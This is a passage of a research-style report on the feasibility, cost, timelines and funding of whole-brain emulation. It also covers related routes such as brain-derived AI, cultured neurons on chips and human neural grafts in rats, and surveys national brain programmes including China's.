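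This doesn't help with memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, including idle ones. At 16 bytes per synapse, that takes 2.7 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues' model can't form lasting memories, and adding the update rules that would let it do so roughly doubles the storage. Using less precise numbers brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take roughly 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce that to 10,000, but nobody has tested what that would do to a realistic brain model.

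The memo's middle estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has enough fast memory to hold the model (5.4 petabytes). Machines of its class cost around $600 million. Prices will probably fall more slowly than you would expect from AI chips' advertised processing speeds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, processing power triples every two years, while the speed of reading from memory grows 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips grows 1.4-fold.

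Those links also limit how fast an emulation could think. In each step, the 20,000 chips need about 11 microseconds just to calculate the neurons, and they must also exchange results. At normal speed they have 100 microseconds per step. At five times normal speed they have 20, which is tight but possible, and at ten times they have 10, which isn't enough. Even at five times normal speed, an emulation would cost $8,000 per hour of work, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Copying a skilled worker, the main economic attraction of emulation, would make no commercial sense at these prices.

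All these numbers depend on this level of detail being the right one. The estimates in the 2008 roadmap ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. If the low end is right, engineers might eventually train a small, cheap network to copy the emulation's behaviour, though the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### When it might happen

Schons estimates that an accurate model of a fly or fish larva could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and if that works too, a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, as late as the 2090s.

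Another common figure is a 50% chance by 2064. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum repeats it in a sceptical article, *Everything and More* (2022), citing Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model draws random values for everything its builder is unsure of, runs many times, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg's model drew values for computing needs, funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience.

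The 2064 median assumes that emulation will eventually arrive, a condition that usually gets left out. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that emulation will ever work should read it as a 25% chance by 2064. Another version of the paper has a median of 2059, with a quarter of the probability before 2047 and a quarter after 2074. The model assumes that computing stops getting cheaper relative to the money available around 2040, and it predates both expansion microscopy and the AI boom. It is better evidence of how wide the uncertainty was in 2014 than of when emulation would arrive.

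Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is far more ambitious. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. No published plan would produce a mouse connectome by then. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. In December 2024, Payne forecast a complete mouse connectome in five years, and McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports a general estimate of another 10 to 15 years. To meet its schedule, Eon would have to map a mouse brain sooner than any of these plans and forecasts suggest, or guess most of the wiring.

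### Why most expect AGI first

Most forecasts for AGI are earlier than Schons's estimate of the late 2040s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Only the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, overlaps with Schons's estimate. Its median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey.

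In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because it had a well-defined goal that existing technology might reach if it kept improving, whereas nobody could tell how far away AI was. Since then AI has attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, while emulation gets perhaps tens of millions a year and has fewer than 500 people working on it directly. AI developers can also test an idea by running code, while emulation researchers have to wait for tissue to grow, fix and swell. Emulation could still come first if there were a long international pause in AI development, or if emulation were funded on the scale of AI.

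If AGI does come first, it could help to build emulations. According to the memo, superintelligent AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write software almost instantly, so the remaining delays would be physical. Neurons need months to mature in a dish. The team would want to scan at least one whole mouse and test the resulting emulation first, because a mistake in scanning a human would destroy the only original. Fixing, expanding and staining a human brain takes several weeks however many machines are available. The memo estimates about six months in total if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but gives a year or more as the more realistic figure. Testing on monkeys would add to that.

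With AI that is only about as capable as people, it would take longer. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work much, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which rely on skills that researchers learn over years in the laboratory.

Bostrom argued in his book on superintelligence, according to the notes of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, that how much warning we get before the first human emulation depends on whether scanning, computing or modelling matures last. Computing now looks likely to be ready first. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, which could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. So the hundredth working emulation might come soon after the first, and the warning would have to come from progress in emulating animals.

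### Why it might never work

Mandelbaum argues that emulation seemed feasible only because its supporters expected to copy the brain's wiring without understanding the rest. But the wiring leaves out much that affects the mind, including serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make someone calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing any connections. An emulation needs far more data if the details that matter are smaller than a neuron, and Mandelbaum considers it unfeasible if it has to copy the brain molecule by molecule.

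Mandelbaum also considers a theory of consciousness on which only the right biological material can have experiences. If it is true, an emulation would feel nothing, and he suspects that a being without feelings would have no desires and so no reason to do anything. He claims only that nobody has ruled the theory out, not that it is true.

The argument about chemistry is a strong objection to the claim that a connectome is enough, but few people working on emulation make that claim. The 2008 roadmap already included a level of emulation with neurotransmitter concentrations, and Schons lists hormones and other chemical signals among his requirements. Expansion microscopy can label some of the receptors these chemicals act on. The main problem is the amount of computation needed to simulate the chemistry. The roadmap's estimate for the neurotransmitter level is 10²⁵ operations a second, about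 700,000 times as many as the model above. Modellers might need far fewer, because many of these chemicals act slowly and over whole regions, but nobody has shown that a simpler simulation would work.

Mandelbaum's worry about motivation is weaker. An emulation that reproduced everything that causes a person's behaviour would behave as that person does, whether or not it felt anything. The worry would be justified only if the missing feelings corresponded to some physical process that the emulation also left out, and the question would again be how much detail an emulation needs.

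The physicist Richard Jones goes further than Mandelbaum and argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain's molecules, which he considers infeasible. If an emulation does need that much detail, he is almost certainly right that it is infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second and rarely more than a few millionths, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. They think even a single neuron can't be simulated this way for any useful length of time, and expect such simulations only to supply numbers for simpler models.

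Some evidence suggests that simpler models could work. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's fast dynamics seem to tolerate fairly large errors. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so researchers can read at least one important property from an image. The effects of drugs suggest that mood and memory are more sensitive, so the fast dynamics may need much less detail than the update rules.

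Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on brain mapping, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on how much detail would be "good enough". Schons's proposed $100 million programme on flies and fish could provide an answer by collecting wiring, recordings and molecular labels from the same animals and testing which kinds of data improve the model. If a fly model with all three still failed, the critics would have a much stronger case, and the programme would have cost 1% or less of the price of a human emulation.

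## Which other brain-based routes could produce a human-level mind?

Brain-derived AI is the most plausible of the other routes, because it needs to copy only the brain's methods and would run on ordinary computers. But nobody has shown that an algorithm read from a brain map beats the best conventional AI. Neurons grown in a dish have learned very simple games, but a human brain has more than 40,000 times as many neurons as even a large organoid. Human brain tissue grafted into rats grows larger and matures further than it does in a dish, until it runs out of room in the skull.

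### How to take an algorithm from a brain

Somebody who only wants the brain's methods can work from a small piece of tissue, and a mouse's may do. There are four steps:

1. Record the neurons while the animal sees or does something.
2. Map the wiring of the same piece of tissue.
3. Work out the tissue's update rules.
4. Rebuild the circuit and the rules in software, and train the result on new data.

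The largest attempt so far is MICrONS, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA committed $100 million to it, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) explains that the agency wanted software that could recognise patterns as well as its human analysts. Researchers recorded 76,000 cells in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched video clips, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. They published the results in April 2025.

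In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, John Ngai writes that the answer to whether AI can learn from how brains learn is now closer to "yes". But his examples are all discoveries about the brain, and he expects the benefits for AI to come later. Meanwhile, engineers have made huge progress on image recognition without a map of the brain.

MICrONS covered the first two steps. For the third, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues worked backwards from behaviour in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* (2024). They assumed that the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, is an unknown function g(x, y, w, r) of the sending neuron's activity x, the receiving neuron's activity y, the synapse's current strength w, and any reward r. They wrote g as a sum of simple terms with adjustable coefficients, simulated an animal that learns by that rule, and adjusted the coefficients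 until the simulated animal's behaviour matched the real animal's.

They first tried this on simulated neurons whose learning rule they already knew. The method recovered the rule, Δw = xy − y²w. The first term strengthens a synapse when both neurons are active, and the second stops it from growing without limit. The method still worked well with recordings from only half the neurons. They then applied it to 18 real flies choosing between two odours in a Y-shaped chamber. The best-fitting rule included a term that weakens strong synapses, so flies seem to forget actively, though a little more slowly than they learn.

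That is one rule for one kind of synapse, in a part of the fly's brain that scientists already understood fairly well. Mehta and colleagues warn that the method may find the wrong rule if the connectome leaves out information that matters for learning. Mammalian cortex has many more cell types, and each might have its own rule.

Brain-derived AI has a much easier target than emulation. An emulation fails if it differs too much from the original brain, but engineers can change a borrowed algorithm however they like as long as it works. The resulting AI also has no memories from the animal or person who supplied the tissue.

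A mind built by copying only the brain's learning algorithm may not have human motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap from the Amaranth Foundation, Princeton and other institutions, presents people as a good model for safe AI because they cope with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. But people are born with drives such as hunger, fear and attachment as well as an ability to learn. The developer would have to supply these drives separately, and could end up with a system that learns like a person but has different goals.

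### Does a brain's wiring make better AI?

An easy way to look for useful algorithms in a connectome is to wire an artificial network the same way. If the wiring matters, the network should learn better than one with scrambled wiring.

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons. They kept its wiring and connection strengths fixed and trained only the links into and out of it. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a network wired like the adult fly's visual system to detect the direction of moving edges. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the whole male fly connectome and trained the strength of each connection from scratch. They trained one copy to add numbers with sums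 up to 100, and another to match descriptions written in a 100-word vocabulary to sequences of touches on the fly's legs.

| Study | Test | Real wiring | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Classifying small photographs | 58% correct | 52% (fixed random layer) |
| Dhiman | Motion, unequal starting points | 0.514 error | 0.698 error (random wiring) |
| Dhiman | Motion, equal starting points | 0.516 error | 0.517 error (partly rewired) |
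| Cho and colleagues | Addition | 93% correct | 68% (rewired) |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions to touches | 62% correct | 44% (rewired) |

The first result is little evidence about the fly's wiring, because Yu and colleagues did not compare it with a scrambled connectome. In Dhiman's study, the network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster only because both networks started with settings that an earlier network had learned using the real wiring. When the starting settings favored neither network, the advantage disappeared, even against completely random wiring. But Dhiman looked only at the first ten training steps, so the real wiring could still have helped later.

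Cho and colleagues give the best evidence that the wiring helps. In their rewired networks, each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but fewer than 1% of the original connections remained. In a further test on the language task, the real wiring scored 71%, and the best of 20 rewired networks scored 59%. But this advantage might come simply from two-way connections. In the real fly, 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. If two-way connections explain the whole advantage, engineers can add them to any network without a connectome. The next experiment should therefore scramble the wiring but keep the two-way connections.

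Other results are less encouraging. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) describes a stricter test on the fly's memory centre, in which connections are moved only between neighbouring cells. The difference between the real and rewired networks changed sign depending on the threshold chosen for one type of neuron. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of fly wiring can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences are enough to break trained models.

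None of these networks does anything that is hard to do with conventional software. They are a reason to keep looking for useful structure in brains, but they are a long way from a human-level algorithm.

### Flourish

Flourish, a startup founded in 2025, has much more money for this search than any of the groups above. One founder, Thomas Reardon, started the project that became Microsoft's Internet Explorer and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He then sold Meta the company CTRL-labs, which made a wristband that reads nerve signals. Another founder, Rob Williams, was a senior executive at Amazon.

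The idea came from MICrONS, according to Catalio, an investment firm that says it co-founded Flourish. Catalio's managing partner, Jacob Vogelstein, conceived and led MICrONS at IARPA. His brother Joshua, a professor at Johns Hopkins, also co-founded Flourish, according to a Citybiz item reproduced on Simplify's *Flourish AI*. Both brothers worked on the fly-larva study by Yu and colleagues.

In June 2026 Flourish announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Wired report. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reported that he first committed about $50 million and then nearly doubled it. Lux Capital and Google's venture fund GV led the round, and Reardon was also a venture partner at Lux, as Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims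 for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) noted during the negotiations.

Flourish plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be the cortex's repeating unit of computation. It wants to turn its findings into software rather than new kinds of chip, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. The planned system, Cortex AI, would run on 20 to 50 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years, and wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

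Reardon's main argument is that people learn from far less data than language models do. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while a baby learns a language from a few hundred thousand utterances. The brain also uses far less energy. Running on 20 watts for 20 years, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in about two minutes. But a company trains a model once and can then serve millions of people with it, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

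When it raised the money, Flourish had not shown a working model, a benchmark result or a product. Investors were paying for the founders' records and the possibility that a "core algorithm" exists. It may not exist, because the brain could owe its abilities to hundreds of specialised circuits that evolved for different purposes. Understanding a cortical column would then explain only some of those abilities.

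Brain-derived AI could probably reach human level eventually, since the human brain shows that such algorithms are possible. It may well arrive as an improvement to conventional AI rather than a rival. The clearest sign of progress would be a system that learns a language or a trade from about as much experience as a person needs, and keeps learning without losing old skills. Its developers should also show that performance drops when they replace the brain-derived part with an ordinary one. A consumer product that learns continuously would be weaker evidence, because engineers might achieve that without neuroscience.

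Such a system would be hard to oversee because it would look like any other software. No person would be scanned, so inspectors would have no donor's consent to check, and scanning a few cubic millimetres of mouse brain doesn't require a factory full of microscopes. Rules that identify dangerous AI by the amount of computing used to train it might also miss the system, because it will need very little computing if Flourish succeeds.

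### Neurons on a chip

Other companies want to use living neurons directly. Technicians grow neurons from stem cells on a plate of electrodes, which can stimulate the cells and record their activity. Software turns data into patterns of electrical pulses and interprets the cells' response.

Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, published the best-known experiment in 2022. In a system they called DishBrain, they connected cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Pulses in one area signaled the ball's position, and the cells' activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular pulse after a hit and four seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss. The team based this design on a theory in neuroscience that networks of neurons change in ways that make their input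 more predictable.

The cultures' rallies got longer within five minutes of play, while cultures that received no feedback did not improve. The rallies were still short, whereas a few lines of code can play Pong perfectly. The claim in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience" annoyed other scientists most. The company defined sentience as responding adaptively to sensory input, which is much less than most people mean by the word. Fuat Balcı and a large group of colleagues replied in the same journal in 2023 that the experiment did not support claims of sentience or intelligence.

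Another 2023 experiment, called Brainoware, used a brain organoid to identify which of eight people was speaking in recordings of Japanese vowels. Conventional software learned to interpret the organoid's responses, much as Yu and colleagues trained only the links around their fly connectome. The organoid probably learned something too, although this arrangement can work even if the tissue learns nothing. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training, and a drug that blocks changes in synapses prevented the improvement.

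In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a self-contained unit that costs about $35,000 and keeps neurons alive for up to six months. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents remote access to organoids on electrodes. The Biological Computing Co., founded by two American neurosurgeons, raised $25 million in early 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million*). In 2021, the founders had fed stock prices into a dish of neurons and found that the cells responded to patterns in the data. The company's first products use recordings from neurons to design better software for images and video, so they are closer to brain-derived AI. The founders hope to have living cells working inside data centres in five to ten years.

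One of the founders told Garfinkle that the brain is billions of times more energy-efficient than silicon. Flourish's figure is about 30, because it compares one graphics card with one whole brain. Such ratios depend almost entirely on what counts as the same amount of work. They also leave out the energy used by the equipment that feeds cultured neurons and keeps them warm.

### Why the tissue stays small

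Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take at least 43,000 large organoids. Placed side by side, they would still lack a brain's long-range connections and division into regions. Growing one large piece instead faces three main obstacles.

The most immediate obstacle to growing larger brain organoids is blood supply. Oxygen and nutrients can diffuse only a fraction of a millimetre into living tissue, so the cells in the middle of a larger organoid die. Researchers can slice organoids, add cells that form vessels, or pump fluid through channels, but none of these methods yet supports anything close to a whole brain.

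Human neurons also mature slowly. Aaron Gordon and colleagues found in 2021 that organoids took 250 to 300 days to reach a stage resembling the brain around birth. A developer who wanted adult abilities might have to wait years, whereas a software company can train a network in weeks and copy it immediately. Nobody can copy a trained culture, so whatever it learned is lost when it dies.

Getting information in and out is another problem. The electrode array used for DishBrain could record about 1,000 channels at once, while a human optic nerve has about a million fibres. A brain also needs a body, or something similar, to learn from. Without these connections, a large organoid would have many neurons but almost no information to process.

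Cultured tissue is therefore very unlikely to reach human level before AI does. The first warning sign would be an organoid several centimetres across with working blood vessels. Later signs would be tissue that remembered a task for weeks, or learned a second task faster because it had learned the first. A high score on one game would be much weaker evidence, since the software around the cells can produce most of that score.

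Oversight has a better starting point for human neural tissue than for software, because the cells come from a donor, suppliers and laboratories keep records of them, and university ethics committees already review such research. The tissue carries the donor's genes but not their memories. Oversight is more likely to be missing in commercial use, where a customer who rents neurons over the internet sees a programming interface and may never deal with anyone who reviews biomedical research.

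### Human neurons in rats

A living host solves several of these problems. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford put human cortical organoids into a touch-processing region of newborn rats' brains. The rats had no working immune system, so their bodies would not reject the tissue. Their blood vessels grew into the grafts, which grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere of the cortex. The human neurons grew about six times larger than matching cells in a dish.

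The grafts also became part of the rats' circuits, where they responded to sensory input and could influence behaviour. Some human neurons fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also made the human neurons sensitive to light and gave thirsty rats water when they licked a spout during flashes of blue light. After 15 days of training, switching on the human neurons made the rats lick. The rats did no better or worse than other rats on tests of memory and anxiety.

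Dennis Jgamadze and colleagues reported in 2023 that grafts can also connect in adult rats. They put organoids into the rats' injured visual cortex, and some human neurons responded to lights and patterns shown to the animals. Both teams had mainly medical aims. Revah's group wanted to study developmental disorders in human cells, and Jgamadze's hoped to repair brain damage.

A rat will not acquire a human-level mind from grafts of human neurons. Its brain weighs about two grams and a human brain about 1,300, so even a rat's skull filled with human neurons would hold a tiny fraction of the number in a human brain. The brain around a graft would also still be a rat's, including the regions that send the graft its input. The possibility is harder to rule out in larger animals, particularly monkeys and apes, whose brains are bigger and organised more like ours. I would worry most about grafts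 made early in development that spread through many regions. Adult grafts confined to one injured area carry less risk.

The sign to watch for is an animal that can do something no ordinary member of its species can, such as learn a much longer sequence or solve a new kind of problem. Researchers would have to compare it with animals that received grafts from their own species, since any extra tissue might have some effect. An animal welfare committee and a human stem cell committee would normally review such an experiment. Animal welfare reviewers mostly look for pain and distress, so they could approve an experiment whose main risk is that the animal becomes more capable.

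## Who funds and directs the research today?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Including overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software brings the total to 5,000 at most. The count depends on who qualifies as working on emulation. Carboncopies alone has nearly 100 team members, though its community includes philosophers, writers and educators as well as scientists.

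There isn't much money either. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, spread across many small academic grants. It must define basic neuroscience narrowly, because one American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, received $680 million in 2023. On any definition, emulation gets a small fraction of the money. It depends on maps and recordings that governments and charities fund for medicine and basic science, so most of the people who choose which brains to map are not trying to emulate them.

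### Europe's two attempts to simulate a brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. The Swiss federal government paid for it and the board of the federal institutes of technology supervised it, according to the project. The project closed in 2024. In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the Blue Brain team says it accomplished its mission because it overcame most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically.

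The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million modelled neurons, as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so the team had to infer most of those connections. Such a model may show how typical mouse tissue behaves, but it doesn't copy any particular mouse. The team published its code and data along with around 300 papers. Since 2025, a non-profit foundation has offered virtual laboratories where other researchers can build and run such models.

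In 2013, the European Union promised €1 billion to Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project. Markram said it would reconstruct and simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have got its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

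The Human Brain Project was in trouble within a year. Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which eventually attracted over 750 signatures. They called the project too narrow and badly governed, and wanted its money moved to ordinary research grants if a review couldn't fix these problems. They threatened to boycott the partner projects, which were supposed to supply about half of the budget of €100 million a year, if their demands weren't met. The signatories included Winfried Denk and Moritz Helmstaedter, who pioneered the mapping of neurons with electron microscopes, so opposition to large brain-mapping projects doesn't fully explain the protest.

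Independent reviewers told the project to sharpen its goals and bring cognitive research back. In February 2015 its board abolished the three-person committee.

The project ended in September 2023 after spending €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. (The Commission's expert assessment, by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* includes partners' contributions in that total, which fits the lower EU figure.)

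The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, but not a simulated human brain. It also mapped part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Two experimental computers with brain-like designs, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, became services that outside researchers can use. Doctors at 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether a computer model fitted to a patient's brain scans helps surgeons find where seizures start. The researchers call these models "digital twins", but the models are simulations rather than emulations because scans don't show individual neurons.

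Pipa and colleagues judge the project a success. They say its specific objective was to build shared digital infrastructure for collecting, analysing and modelling data about the brain, and report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. They did not invent this standard afterwards, since infrastructure was one of the aims from the beginning, but this standard leaves out the promise that made the project famous.

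The infrastructure is EBRAINS, an online platform with over 1,000 datasets, 250 models and more than 10,000 users. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep it running, then reopened the call, and the team won the money on its second attempt. Critics had complained in 2014 that the project was turning into an expensive exercise in database management, and the main thing that survives is a database platform, though a useful one.

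The Human Brain Project is better evidence of how a state programme can fail than of whether emulation is possible, because its modellers never had the connectome of any mammal to work from. The EU paid for a single ambitious goal but distributed the money in four phases to laboratories that competed for separate grants. By the end, the project included 155 institutions in 19 countries, and nobody had the authority to make them build one model. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained that he could see only "bits of the brain".

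### The United States, Japan and Britain

The American BRAIN Initiative also began in 2013, but its founders promised tools for measuring and mapping brains rather than a simulated brain. Congress sets its budget, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of the money through peer-reviewed grants. The part closest to emulation is BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme launched in 2023 to develop ways of mapping a whole mouse brain.

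The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that NIH funding for neuroscience more than doubled between 2008 and 2024, and that officials then began cancelling grants and awarding fewer new ones. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, as a special fund that Congress created in 2016 was running down.

The Trump administration then proposed cutting the whole NIH budget by 41% for 2026. Congress refused, but the agency has been slow to hand out the money. NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026) reports that grants ran 44 days behind their usual pace in the 2025 financial year and 42 days behind in the year to early July 2026. By then, with a quarter of the financial year left, NIH had committed only about half its annual budget. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, told NPR that grants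 she had approved came back because the health department, the budget office or the White House had blocked them. So peer reviewers still rank proposals, but political appointees can now block the ones they dislike.

On 31 August 2026 the BRAIN Initiative gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for a new programme on brain circuits, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). A former recipient called a one-month deadline "crazy". Each grant is worth around $1 million a year, whereas the fly or fish emulation that Schons proposes would cost around $100 million in total.

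In MICrONS, the intelligence agencies' mouse-cortex project, IARPA hired teams to produce a particular dataset, and a programme manager could hold them to it. According to Schons, most of the $100 million went on the wiring map. Schons thinks newer methods could produce a similar dataset for $0.5 million to $5 million. Although an intelligence agency funded the work, anyone can now download the results, including companies and foreign governments.

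Japan's Brain/MINDS programme, which began in 2014, studies the marmoset, a small monkey. It aims mainly to build an atlas of gene activity in the developing marmoset brain and a platform for sharing data, and is motivated by human brain disorders, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Global Brain Initiatives Are Transforming the Way Science Is Conducted and Shared*. British groups took part in the Human Brain Project, and a public laboratory in Cambridge helped complete the connectome of a female fly's brain. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £69 million on more precise brain interfaces, mainly to treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. Neither Brain/MINDS nor the British agency's programme aims to emulate a human brain.

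### How much of China's work is emulation?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied this question for years. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described China as pursuing three routes to general AI at once: conventional machine learning, brain-inspired AI (in which they include whole-brain emulation) and brain-computer interfaces. They profiled about 30 organisations.

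Much depends on what "brain-inspired" means, and *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the term has both loose and strict senses. In the loosest sense it covers all AI, since artificial neural networks borrowed their basic idea from neurons. It can also mean software that matches a human skill, such as picking out an object from its background, by any method. In the strict sense, researchers write equations for what real neurons do and run them on a computer to reproduce the behaviour. Only this sense includes emulation, but it also covers a lot of brain-derived AI.

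The table sorts the best-known Chinese projects by what they do.

| Project | What the researchers work on | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| China Brain Project | Brain disease, monkey models, brain-like chips and algorithms | Medicine, basic science and brain-derived AI |
| International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping | Atlases of cells, genes and long-range connections | Basic science |
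| Fudan University's digital twin brain | 86 billion simplified neurons, wired from brain scans | Simulation |
| BAAIWorm | A worm's neurons, muscles and body | Early work on emulation |
| Zhejiang's "Darwin Mouse" | A computer for 120 million spiking neurons | Brain-like hardware |
| Wuhan's AGI pilot | Large AI models and a simulated society | AI built from scratch |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants and headsets, mostly for patients | Medicine, with some interest in enhancement |
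| Qiyuan Lab | Language models and brain-computer interfaces | Mostly AI built from scratch |

The China Brain Project is the main national programme. It started in 2021 after years of planning, with about 5 billion yuan (around $750 million) for its first five years. In *creating perfect brain storm* (2016), Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist who helped to shape the project, described a medical arm and another that develops brain-computer interfaces, brain-inspired computers and robots. He expected the two to converge by 2030 on tools for detecting brain diseases early, a goal far short of whole-brain emulation. Outsiders can't easily tell what data the project has produced. *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology* tabulates the kinds of data that national brain projects collect, and lists China's as "not available".

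Poo also chairs the primate consortium, which launched in Shanghai in September 2025 and plans to spend 25 years mapping the brains of marmosets, macaques and people. Nine institutions from seven countries had joined by October 2025, according to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). American institutions had stayed out because of tensions with China, although individual American scientists take part. The Shanghai authorities and the central government had pledged money but were still negotiating how much.

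The consortium's atlases would show each type of cell, which genes it uses and where its branches go, but not its synapses. Without synapses, a modeller can't tell which of two neighbouring neurons a third one connects to, so the atlases would fall short of a complete primate connectome, which would matter a great deal for emulation. A coalition of Asian laboratories called SYNAPSE has a more ambitious plan to map a human brain with X-rays at a scale finer than single cells. If China later wants more detail, its advantages include large imaging centres in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen and fewer restrictions on invasive experiments in monkeys.

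Some of the spending is hard to classify. In 2018 Poo's research centre set up a "brain intelligence" park under the Shanghai authorities with a budget of $1.5 billion, according to Hannas and colleagues. Researchers there use cloned monkeys so that differences between animals don't confuse the results. The centre studies brain wiring, language comprehension and computer chips, but no public breakdown shows how much it spends on each.

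The two Chinese projects that can best be described as emulation research are academic models covered in earlier sections. Jianfeng Feng's institute at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. The institute says it has the world's largest brain database, but most of its equipment is for scanning living people, and those scans are far too coarse to show synapses. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, built BAAIWorm, which models an animal with only 300 neurons but copies its biology much more closely. The "Darwin Mouse" computer has about 70% more artificial neurons than a mouse has real ones and runs on 350 to 500 watts. Without a mouse's connectome to load into it, it can run networks of that size quickly but can't emulate a mouse.

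In Wuhan, researchers are trying to reach AGI by deploying AI throughout the city. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the technology company Huawei supply large AI models to local firms. A second group, from Peking University, is building a "social simulator", in which software agents represent millions of residents so that officials can predict how people will respond to a policy. Its developers hope that AI will become more general by learning from this simulated society. Nobody involved models neurons, but *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) calls it "perhaps significant" that two brain-science centres are in the same development zone. I wouldn't read much into their location, because thousands of high-tech organisations share Wuhan's zones and parks.

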